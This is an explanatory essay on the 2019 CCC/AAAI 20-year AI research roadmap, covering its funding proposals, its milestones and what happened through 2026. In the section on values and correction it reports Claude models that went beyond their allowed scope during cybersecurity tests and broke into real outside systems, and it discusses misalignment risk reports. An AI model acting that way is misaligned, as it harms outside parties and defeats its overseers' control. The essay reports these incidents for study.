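# The 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research: Integrated Intelligence, Meaningful Interaction and Self-Aware Learning

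## What is the 20-year roadmap, and how was it made?

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), by Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, is a plan for American research on artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2040. Two organisations sponsored it. The Computing Community Consortium (CCC), part of the Computing Research Association, gathers computer scientists to agree on long-range research aims and presents those aims to policymakers and funders. The other sponsor, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), is a scientific society that had more than 4,000 members at the time. Gil, of the University of Southern California, was its president, and Selman, of Cornell University, was its president-elect. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds much of the basic research at American universities, supported the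 work with two grants. The plan was meant to influence spending by NSF and other agencies.

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) modeled the 20-year roadmap on a robotics research roadmap it had released in 2009. According to the CCC's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* page, the robotics roadmap helped launch the federal National Robotics Initiative two years later. In the summer of 2018, the CCC decided that AI should have something similar and brought in the AAAI as a partner (Computing Community Consortium, 2020). Wright (2019), in *Request Comments on Draft*, wrote that the AI roadmap was meant to inform federal priorities, including investment in AI research, which the White House had just taken up in an executive order.

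Gil and Selman planned three workshops, one for each area of research. In November 2018, Marie desJardins and Ken Forbus led a two-day workshop on *integrated intelligence*, the roadmap's name for combining separate abilities, such as language, planning and memory, in one system. Kathy McKeown and Dan Weld led the second, on 8 and 9 January 2019, on *meaningful interaction*, which means AI that communicates and works with people naturally and responsibly. The next week, Tom Dietterich and Fei-Fei Li led the third, on *self-aware learning*. A self-aware learner can judge which cases it handles reliably and which are beyond it; the term does not refer to consciousness.

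The 91 researchers who took part came from 41 academic institutions and nine industrial partners. Most of the listed participants worked at universities, and a few worked at Microsoft, Google, Amazon and smaller firms. None came from OpenAI or DeepMind, two companies whose stated aim was general AI. Gil and Selman did, however, compare the laboratories they proposed to DeepMind, which had about 400 AI scientists and 600 software developers.

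The writing went quickly. On 28 January 2019, ten days after the last workshop, Gil and Selman presented a preliminary version to more than 500 people at a town hall during the AAAI's annual conference. A draft summary went online on 13 March. In March and April, according to a timeline by the CCC's chair, Hill (2019), the organisers briefed the White House science office, NSF, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Congress. These officials therefore heard the main recommendations before most researchers could read the full draft, which came out on 13 May with about two weeks for comments. The final version followed on 6 August.

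Some of the recommendations expanded between the May draft and the August release. In the list Wright published with the draft, the proposed research centres had "multi-year" funding and no stated size. In *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for AI Research in the US is Released*, Wright (2019) reported that the funding would last a decade and gave a head count for each centre. AI ethics and policy, and the future of work, had also become separate recommendations.

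### Vignettes, milestones and due dates

Gil and Selman start from six areas in which they expected AI to benefit society: health, education, business, science, social policy and national security. The workshop reports illustrate these with 18 vignettes, short fictional scenes in which a person or an organisation uses a future AI system. The participants worked out which abilities the system in each scene would need, and then which research problems stood in the way. For each problem they wrote a stretch goal, which they hoped research would achieve by 2040, and a few milestones leading up to it. The milestones are usually set at 5, 10 and 15 years, though some problems have a 20-year milestone instead.

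One example of the format is the plan for robotics middleware, the shared software that lets a robot's cameras, planning program and motors work together. The stretch goal is for highly capable, trustworthy AI to be commonplace in every kind of robot by 2040. Within 5 years, the participants wanted a new generation of middleware to be widely deployed, with testing standards for real-world conditions. Within 10 years, they wanted industry to adopt robust security and safety standards, and within 20, they wanted a rich supply of applications that protect privacy and run on different robots.

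The roadmap gives no calendar years for its milestones. The 5-year milestones fell due in about 2024 or 2025, the 10-year ones fall due in about 2029 or 2030, and the 15-year ones in about 2034 or 2035. The earlier date in each pair comes from counting forward from the release in August 2019, and the later date from counting back from the stretch goals in 2040. The one-year difference matters less than the wording, because a term like "widespread deployment" has no number attached to it and fair-minded people could disagree about whether it has happened.

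Gil and Selman also wrote that even after 20 years of this research, AI systems would be "far from having general intelligent capabilities". That may be why the roadmap sets dozens of separate goals instead of aiming for a single system.

### The case for public money

Most early AI research took place in universities. Gil and Selman argue that by 2019 the means to continue it had moved to companies, which had the data, special-purpose computers and large staffs of engineers, and generally did not share what they built. One example is the knowledge graph, a store of facts about people, places and products in a form that a machine can search. Google's graph held about 1 billion entities and 70 billion statements about them, and no university could realistically rebuild it. Another is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, whose underlying neural network the company never released.

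In Gil and Selman's view, companies would not use their resources on the hardest questions, because advertising and product recommendation drove most of their AI research and they needed results soon. Academics asked the long-term questions, but since the mid-1980s they had relied mainly on short grants to small laboratories, typically enough for two or three faculty members, so they could not run large experiments in real settings. Many were leaving for industry, where the salaries and data were better, and their departure threatened the teaching of the next generation. Gil and Selman concluded that neither side could solve the next round of problems alone, and that public money should give universities the resources they lacked.

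The roadmap supported its case with history. Speech recognition took four decades of work, mostly in universities, before it became an everyday product. The basic ideas behind today's neural networks existed in the 1980s, but computers weren't yet powerful enough to make them practical. Large public projects had also succeeded, including the $2.7 billion Human Genome Project and the $1.1 billion observatory that detected gravitational waves. Other governments were already funding AI, with Germany committing €3 billion and France €1.5 billion.

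Universities clearly lacked data and computing power in 2019, and NSF still describes access as very uneven in 2026. The claim that companies stick to near-term products is weaker, and AlphaGo is itself a counterexample because it wasn't built as a commercial product. The historical cases are all successes, so they show that patient funding can succeed but not how often it does. Most of the people making the case also came from institutions that would receive the money.

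Gil and Selman wanted a national infrastructure of open datasets, software and test facilities, with recurring competitions to steer work towards hard problems. They also proposed national research centres, each spread over several universities and receiving about $100 million a year for at least ten years, enough for roughly 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students. They wanted "mission-driven" laboratories too, such as working hospitals, homes and schools equipped for AI research. Each laboratory would receive about $100 million a year for several decades, plus running costs. Training would range from primary school to the retraining of technicians, and would include ethics at every level. All of this would be funded in addition to existing research grants, which they thought should also grow.

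### What the government then built

Two months after the release, on 8 October 2019, NSF and four other federal departments and agencies invited universities to propose AI research institutes. The call, the National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2019), offered each institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years, with no more than $4 million in any one year. Gil and Selman had proposed $100 million a year for each centre, and at least $1 billion over its full term. Wright (2019), in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes*, acknowledged on the CCC's behalf that the institutes were "considerably less ambitious" than the roadmap's centres, but thought they could be a down-payment.

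The roadmap probably influenced the National Science Foundation (NSF) to create the institutes, and people at the Computing Community Consortium (CCC) saw a connection. In a talk, Hill called the project "a mega success" and ended its timeline with more than $100 million from NSF. The CCC reported in 2020 that the call for proposals had cited the roadmap. In the call itself, NSF traces the programme to the government's 2019 strategic plan for AI research, which drew in turn on "visioning activities in the scientific community", of which the roadmap was one. Neither Hill, the CCC nor NSF claims in these accounts that NSF would not have acted without the roadmap.

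The first seven institutes followed in August 2020, five under NSF and two under the Department of Agriculture, at $20 million each over five years. NSF described them as the largest federal investment in AI research and training up to that time, in an announcement reproduced in Wright (2020), *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes*. NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, reported 25 institutes in fiscal year 2025. At about $4 million a year each, they cost roughly as much together as the roadmap proposed for a single centre. NSF's budget explains much of this difference. By its own figures, NSF spent $635.65 million on AI in fiscal year 2024, so six centres of the proposed size would have used nearly all of it.

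Gil and Selman had asked for a decade of stability, and the institutes have at least begun to outlast their first grants. In July 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), with contributions from Capital One and Intel, put $100 million into five institutes and a hub that connects the network. According to *NSF announces $100 million investment in National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes awards*, three of the five were continuing from 2020, those for the foundations of machine learning, AI in classrooms and the design of molecules. The classroom institute is the closest to the roadmap's idea of a school that is also a laboratory, and its tools and teaching materials have benefited more than 6,000 pupils and educators.

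The best available summary for 2026 is Granted's *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (2026), which deserves some caution because Granted sells grant-writing software. It reports about 29 institutes in the network and two further renewals, one of which increased funding for a physics institute at MIT from $4 million to $4.98 million a year. In 2025, NSF declined to renew a weather and ocean forecasting institute that had brought together seven universities. If the summary is right, four of NSF's original five institutes have received a second term of funding. The latest general call, the National Science Foundation's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), covered awards up to fiscal year 2025. NSF has not issued another, so new applicants have no open call for now.

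Shared infrastructure took longer. In the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, Congress told NSF to set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a common pool of computing power, data and training for researchers and students. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) argued, much as the roadmap did, that unequal access narrows both the range of people in the field and the range of ideas. It asked for $2.6 billion over six years (Stanford HAI, *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource*, 2023). NSF opened a pilot in January 2024, which had reached about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states by September 2026, according to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026).

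The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026) reports that NSF is now making the resource permanent. Its main step so far is an operations centre, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with $35 million over five years. That money pays for coordination, a single web portal and user support, so it is not directly comparable with the task force's $2.6 billion. Other federal programmes, universities and companies provide the computing. More than 25 private partners take part, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Gil and Selman had recommended such partnerships, but they had also warned that open resources tend to become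 entangled in commercial interests, and gave the example of a Google data repository that the company shut within months.

No law yet establishes the resource. The CREATE AI Act, which would do so, passed the House Science Committee by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). The National Science Foundation (NSF) has meanwhile added a $100 million programme for up to ten state and regional hubs. Its announcement, *New NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs*, describes access to AI infrastructure as "highly uneven across the nation". NSF's share of the funding will go mainly to coordination, technical staff and training, and the hubs must get most of their computing power through partners.

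NSF's handling of existing grants has gone partly against the roadmap. Its yearly spending on AI rose from "more than $500 million" in 2020 to $635.65 million in 2024. But in April 2025 it began cancelling large numbers of grants that the Department of Government Efficiency judged too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Government Executive reports that the cancelled work included research on detecting deepfakes and other AI topics. The roadmap had recommended bringing more women and minorities into AI research.

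## How did it propose to combine many abilities in one AI system?

By 2019 researchers could build separate programs to translate text, plan delivery routes and recognise objects in photographs. They knew much less about how to build a single system that could do all three and apply what it learned in one task to another. Gil and Selman wrote that the field lacked "an understanding or science" of how to integrate such abilities, and participants in the workshop on integrated intelligence set out to identify what that science would need.

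The roadmap left the basic design open. A system could be one uniform program, a fixed set of specialised modules, or a set of modules that rearranges itself for each task. It could store knowledge as symbols (explicit statements such as "Paris is the capital of France") or as the connection strengths inside a neural network, which people can't read as facts. The roadmap also left open whether a system should be goal-driven, working out the steps to a goal, or data-driven, reacting to whatever comes in.

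The participants wanted a formal language for describing how a system is organised, similar to the one early computer architects developed for hardware. Researchers could then compare designs and analyse their reliability in theory as well as by experiment.

### What Jane's assistant would need

The roadmap's first vignette describes Jane, who has type 1 diabetes, anxiety and a rare allergy to sesame. An AI personal assistant has helped her for years. It monitors her blood sugar, reads her medical records, follows diabetes research and talks with her when she is under stress. If signs of anxiety or depression pass a set level, it contacts her doctor with her permission. It also discovered the allergy by connecting her symptoms with a recent change in her diet.

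An assistant like this needs several components: language, planning, medical reasoning and the ability to interpret sensor readings. The participants wanted developers to be able to choose off-the-shelf components and connect them, adding no more complexity than the job requires. This is difficult because components that work well alone can rest on different assumptions and interfere with each other. In a medical system, someone also has to vouch for how the combined components behave.

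The components would share a *memory*, which the participants modelled on human memory. Working memory holds the task in hand, such as Jane's current conversation. Episodic memory records particular events and their circumstances, such as what she ate before a bad reaction. Semantic memory holds general knowledge, such as the fact that tahini contains sesame. Most learning systems of the time kept only generalisations and discarded the examples. A system that also kept the episodes could reason from a single past case and cite that case when explaining its advice.

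*Metareasoning* is a system's reasoning about its own knowledge and performance. It would let Jane's assistant recognise that it knows too little about a new drug, or decide when to spend time learning instead of answering. The participants wanted this ability because a lifelong assistant would have to do most of its own upkeep. Leading AI systems needed hundreds or even thousands of engineers to build and maintain them, and no one can assign such a team to each patient.

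*Contextualization* means adapting a general system to a particular person, organisation or purpose. In 2019 Amazon's Alexa could learn a few preferences, but users could not tell it how to behave, or have it act differently at work and at home. The participants wanted adaptation that lasted through every stage of life, covered all of a person's activities and carried over to the next assistant they bought. They also wanted users to own their data, and users' interests to come before the manufacturer's.

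Finally, the assistant would need *knowledge repositories*, stores of facts and relations in a form that machines can reason with. Commercial ones mostly held simple facts, such as which actors appeared in which film. Jane's assistant would also have to know how people usually behave, what causes what, and which social norms apply. The participants estimated that everyday cultural knowledge amounts to roughly a billion facts, far more than most reasoning programs had handled.

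Deduction alone would not handle so much material, so the participants wanted to combine it with analogy, which reasons from one case to a similar one, and abduction, which looks for the best explanation of what has happened. The discovery of Jane's allergy is an example of abduction. Ken Forbus, one of the workshop's two leaders, is known for his research on analogy, which may explain the weight it received.

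The government would support this with an Open Knowledge Network, a public counterpart to companies' private knowledge graphs. Anyone could contribute to it, and each statement would include its source and the conditions under which it is true. For example, a person is a student only for certain years, and seagulls are common only near the coast.

### The route through language models

On 14 February 2019, while the organisers were still drafting the roadmap, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a large language model trained to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications*, GPT-2 could do rudimentary reading comprehension, translation, question answering and summarisation without being trained specifically for any of these tasks. The results were often poor, but a single uniform network had learned several abilities. Its successors,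 trained with more data and computing power, became much better at all of them.

Knowledge entered these models in the same way. The fact that tahini contains sesame, for example, appears in many sentences of a language model's training text, and training adjusts the model's connections until it tends to complete such sentences correctly. This takes little manual work and covers an enormous range of subjects, including much of the common sense that researchers had struggled to write out by hand. But nobody can easily look up a single fact inside the network, correct it or trace its source, and the model learns nothing about events after its training ends.

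Developers made up for these weaknesses by adding parts around the model. With *retrieval*, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and gives them to the model along with the question. With *tools*, the model writes a request, such as to run a calculation or search the web, and another program carries it out and returns the result as text. With *memory*, a program saves notes about the user and inserts them into later conversations. Plain text connects all these parts, which is the job the participants had given to a shared memory with a common representation.

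Today's assistants mix the designs that the workshop had listed. They have a uniform network at the centre with modules around it. They work towards the user's goal and can change their plan after each new result. Developers arrived at this arrangement mostly by trial and error, without the science of integration that was supposed to come first, and they still choose between designs mainly by building and testing them.

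### How the milestones stand

Two of the 5-year milestones are clearly met. The first was that developers could build a system by selecting and configuring ready-made components, which is now ordinary practice. The second was that systems could extend their initial knowledge and behaviour to fit a particular setting. Users can now give an assistant standing instructions in plain language, supply their own documents, and have it draw on earlier conversations, as ChatGPT has done since April 2025. Portability is further off, because a user's history mostly stays with the company that runs the assistant.

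The memory milestone is about half met. Systems can retrieve many kinds of knowledge across many tasks, but the milestone also required them to track how uncertain each piece of information is, and a saved note or retrieved passage usually has no such estimate. A harder milestone, set for about 2034, is for memory systems to distinguish clearly between solid memories, plausible reconstructions and imaginings. This is hard for language models because they produce both remembered and invented facts by the same process of predicting words.

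For metareasoning, the participants' goal was that after 5 years, at least 20 percent of a system's maintenance and extensions would come from users' interaction with it rather than from redesign by an AI engineer. After 10 years, the share would be at least 80 percent. Nobody seems to track this share, and it depends on what counts as an extension. Users probably passed 80 percent long ago if every saved preference, custom instruction and connected tool counts, but the share is close to zero if only changes to the underlying model count, because companies make those when they train a new version.

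The participants also did not plan for a third source of labour, AI working for the engineers. Anthropic, a leading AI company, now publishes figures on how far it has automated its own research and development tasks. Such automation may achieve the aim of needing fewer people for upkeep, with users contributing less than the participants assumed in the milestone.

Several milestones for knowledge and reasoning are difficult to judge because they prescribe a method as well as a result. One, due in about 2034, is for AI to understand a long sequence of events with many actors, such as a film, "through analogy and abduction". Models that accept video can already answer questions about long recordings, but it is unclear whether they do so by analogy. Another milestone called for "robust" reasoning over knowledge bases of up to a billion facts by about 2024, without defining "robust". Most assistants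 don't use a knowledge base at all. A third was to create such knowledge bases automatically from text, images and tables. The ability to do this now exists, since language models can extract facts and relations on request.

In 2023 the National Science Foundation and other agencies put $26.7 million into 18 projects to build a prototype of the Open Knowledge Network. But the leading language models became widely useful without it. A public store with a source attached to every statement would still help people check a model's output, though this is a smaller role than the participants had in mind.

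### The dispute over built-in knowledge

On 13 March 2019, the day the roadmap's draft summary went online, the computer scientist Rich Sutton published a short essay called *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs, which helped at first but later held back progress. General methods that could use more computing power, chiefly search and learning, eventually overtook those programs. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. If the argument is right, organising a billion facts by hand is a poor use of effort.

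Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in *A Better Lesson* that people had only moved human ingenuity into the design of the networks, for example by building in the assumption that an object stays the same object when it shifts across an image. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, made a fuller case for hybrid systems in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), arguing that reliable AI would need explicit knowledge and symbolic reasoning alongside learning. He returned to the subject in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (2025). Those two models did better on hard problems when they could write and run code, which is a symbolic tool. On this view, a language model with tools is itself the integrated system that critics of language models had asked for.

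Sutton does not consider language models a complete success either. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn from what people have written and not from their own experience, and predicted that systems that learn from experience would replace them.

Competition mathematics gives a fairly direct comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two systems that combined neural networks with formal, symbolic reasoning. Only a year later it reached gold-medal standard with a more general method, a language model that worked entirely in ordinary mathematical prose. Symbolic tools remain important, however, because mathematicians now rely on Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, to confirm what the models produce.

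The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sutton argues against people writing their knowledge into a system, but his argument allows for a learned model that uses a calculator or a proof checker. Marcus is right that such a combination is a hybrid, but it is very different from the workshop's plan, in which explicit knowledge was to be the foundation.

### "Far from" general intelligence?

Gil and Selman forecast that AI would still be far from general intelligence in 2040. They did not say how to measure the distance, but they adopted a description of human versatility from Stanford's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. The abilities it lists include reasoning, using language, playing difficult games, summarising information and proving mathematical theorems.

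AI has gone well beyond most people on the last of these. In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*, explains that the conjecture concerns how waves focus. A wave can concentrate very strongly, but only briefly, so it is usually far less concentrated than at its peak. Mathematicians had proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. The model used a new auxiliary equation to prove the conjecture in every dimension, which also settled two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture. OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and a version checked in Lean the next day.

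One proof could be a narrow success, but shortly before it, on 6 October, OpenAI had published results on 372 open problems from most broad areas of mathematics. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63 percent of them and settled special cases of another 27 percent, at a very rough cost of $100 to $1,000 each. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, so about nine in ten attempts produced nothing publishable, and OpenAI later withdrew three of the proofs. Even so, no human mathematician works across so many fields.

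Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Science also requires more than answers. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. Looking after Jane for 20 years is a different test, because the system would have incomplete information and no proof checker. The proofs make "far from" hard to defend for abstract reasoning, but they don't show whether it still applies to everything else on the list.

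Forecasters disagree about the rest. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. It defines this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

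The change was sudden, since in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved. The biggest reason for the change was a November report on Anthropic by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI's own contribution explained about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI has raised the pace of progress to about 1.7 times its old level.

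Both inputs are uncertain. As 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) points out, METR's result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how hard it assumed the test questions were. METR also called the 80 percent a guess, and the public version of its report omits the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause. The group checked its dates against several simpler projections, and most also gave 2027 or 2028, but some of these rely on the same recent burst of progress.

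A much larger panel of experts gives later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines general AI as a commercial system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, said 2047.

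If the panel is right, AI in 2040 will still be ten years short of general intelligence, which is not obviously "far". But the panel answered in April and May 2026, before the October proofs and the METR report, and its shorter-range forecasts have already proved too cautious. It expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours, with 80 percent success. METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey closed.

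The same panel had earlier estimated a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These seven famous problems each carry a million-dollar prize. Less than a year later, OpenAI's October announcement included an existence proof for the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics, the subject of one of the seven.

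Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found the same tendency to underestimate progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and AI experts somewhat less, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to expect general AI sooner than the panel does, though not necessarily as soon as 2027. They also suggest that the roadmap's forecast for 2040 is probably wrong.

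## How did it expect AI to work with people, and what ethical problems did it see?

In 2019 people could ask Alexa for the weather or tell Siri to play a song, but they couldn't hold a conversation with either. Engineers built these assistants one subject at a time. The software matched each request to one of a small set of intentions listed in advance and carried little over from one request to the next. It also lacked common sense, so it had no general way to tell that "later today" usually means four or five o'clock for a business meeting and seven or eight for dinner.

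Participants in the workshop on meaningful interaction planned four lines of work to get past these limits. They wanted AI that combines speech with vision and gesture, collaborates with people, helps people interact online, and deserves their trust.

### Speech, vision and privacy

People point, nod and change their tone while they talk. A system that picks up several of these signals can use one to correct another, such as by checking where a speaker is pointing when the words are unclear. The 5-year milestone was for AI to work out what a person is trying to communicate, in a restricted setting, by combining speech with visual input. Developers met it roughly on time. In May 2024 OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, a single model that accepts speech, text and images and can answer aloud in about a third of a second. The 10-year milestone, for voice systems to understand deaf speakers, strong accents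 and rare dialects, is harder because recordings of such speech are scarce.

In one of the roadmap's vignettes, a household robot called Nishi screens four-year-old Andrei for autism, attention deficit disorder and dyslexia, using his play, his behaviour and sleep data from a wearable tracker. Such a robot also records his parents, visitors and playmates, which raises privacy problems. The participants proposed processing such data on the device where possible, discarding video of a gesture once the system has recognised it, and removing bystanders' faces before sending data elsewhere. They also objected to products that exclude people who refuse to share data.

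The Roadmap also set a 5-year milestone for preserving privacy in voice and vision, but privacy has lagged behind AI's ability to process speech and images. Most assistants send speech and images to a company's servers because the best models are too large for a phone. Apple has come closer to the participants' design. Since 2024, it has run smaller models on the device and sent harder requests to servers that are designed to keep no data and whose software outside researchers can inspect.

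Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited systems that infer the emotions of employees or students from their faces, voices or other biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. In another of the roadmap's vignettes, an AI system tracks students' attention and models their emotional state to help a teacher, but a school in the EU probably couldn't use such a system.

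### AI as a teammate

The roadmap's milestones for conversation were an extended dialogue on one subject after 5 years, a personalised one after 10, and the ability to change subjects and return to earlier conversations after 15. Ordinary chatbots now do all three, and they reached the last milestone nearly a decade early.

Teamwork also requires a model of what the other person believes, wants and expects. The participants built on older research into *joint intentions*. Two people carrying a table have a joint intention if each is committed to moving it and to telling the other if the job turns out to be impossible. This explains why a team is more than several people doing separate tasks. The early theories couldn't handle uncertainty or cost. Later ones could, but they took too much computing to be practical.

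The roadmap gave the example of a search-and-rescue robot that finds debris blocking the way to a meeting point. The robot has to infer that its human partner still expects it there, and then explain the change of plan. A team also needs rules about delegation, such as how much the robot may decide alone and who is responsible for the result.

The roadmap's fullest example of such a partnership is Charlie's team of materials scientists. Charlie gives an AI system her goals and constraints, and it searches the literature, proposes experiments, estimates their costs and benefits, and runs most of them on robotic equipment. A second system follows the team's discussions and keeps a written model of what they have agreed to look for. Charlie notices that the model lacks an important constraint and adds it. A colleague sees that the system is relying on a weak causal link and tells it to ignore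 the link. The next experiment succeeds, and the AI drafts much of the paper.

Scientists now have a good part of what the vignette describes, but AI has improved at reading, writing and proposing ideas much faster than laboratories have automated experiments. In the vignette, robots run most of Charlie's tests, while in many real laboratories people still do much of the physical work by hand. If AI gives a team more ideas than it can test, testing and checking become the bottleneck.

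The participants also hoped AI would help strangers cooperate. In one vignette, Susan comes home to an eviction notice that gives her 24 hours to leave. Her AI assistant finds and explains the relevant law, then puts her in touch with people who have fought evictions or rented from the same landlord. To do this well, the assistant must judge what those people would be willing to share and whether their legal advice is right.

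In 2019 software could pick out factual claims in a text but couldn't reliably tell which were false. The participants wanted AI to be able to do this for a whole conversation within 10 years, using material from the web. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) used a similar automated system to extract the checkable claims from thousands of conversations and verify them by web search.

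### Values and correction

People follow many unwritten norms. A colleague may borrow your pen but not your coffee mug, and "what are you doing?" calls for a different answer when the boss asks. The participants wanted AI to take ethical requirements and such contextual clues into account within 5 years, and to handle conflicts between norms within 10. By 2040, AI would also act to prevent unethical behavior by people and other AI systems.

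The roadmap's aim of having AI stop users from doing wrong is in tension with its goal of user control. Within 5 years, users were supposed to be able to correct a system that behaves badly. But to stop a user, the AI has to overrule them, and the user may be right.

Developers now deal with this partly by writing down the behaviour they want. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's rules override those of a business using the model, which override the user's. Anthropic, in a document it calls a constitution, asks its Claude models to give priority to not undermining human oversight, even when this conflicts with their other ethical values.

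Developers have to train a model to behave as these documents describe. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The developer then adjusts the main model until its answers score well. In another method, an AI model compares the answers using the written principles. Both methods produce strong tendencies, but neither guarantees that a model will follow the principles in situations unlike those in training.

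In everyday use, AI assistants meet the correction milestone, since they usually stop doing something when a user tells them to. It seems less clear that AI has met the milestone about ethics and contextual clues. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on with the task. Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

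The rate was much higher in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Such behaviour may be very rare across all uses but still common when a model has a difficult goal and can reach outside the test.

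How much this matters depends on what a misaligned model, one with aims or habits its developers didn't intend, could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that widespread, severe misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

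METR's reviewers agreed with "low" as a best guess, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If they are right, the main reason to think the risk is low will weaken as models improve.

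The roadmap defines AI safety as a branch of systems engineering, concerned with reliability, resilience to failure, monitoring and control. That definition suits a machine that might break down, but METR's reviewers were considering a different danger, a system that works very well towards the wrong goal. People around the project were familiar with this idea. One of its advisers, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, published *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping control of advanced AI, two months after the roadmap appeared.

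### Persuasion and manipulation

One 5-year milestone was for AI to produce persuasive arguments based on experiences and goals it shares with the user, because good teammates argue with each other. Elsewhere in the roadmap, the participants warned about the same ability. They welcomed the idea of a robot health coach that helps its owner eat better, but worried that the company behind it could use the owner's trust to sell expensive meal plans the owner doesn't need, and asked, "Whose interests does the AI serve, and how would one really know?"

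The roadmap set three milestones for AI and persuasion. After 5 years, AI would follow ethical guidelines when it knowingly tries to persuade people. After 10, it would warn users when a person or machine is persuading them against their own preferences, and after 15 it would detect and control malicious persuasion.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. This distinction doesn't cover everything, because the health coach could sell the meal plans by making only true statements and leaving out the cheaper alternatives.

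AI's ability to persuade is now well established. Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Ordinary members of the public moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 8.3. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, the debaters still moved opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

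The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with listeners' sense that the other party had made things up.

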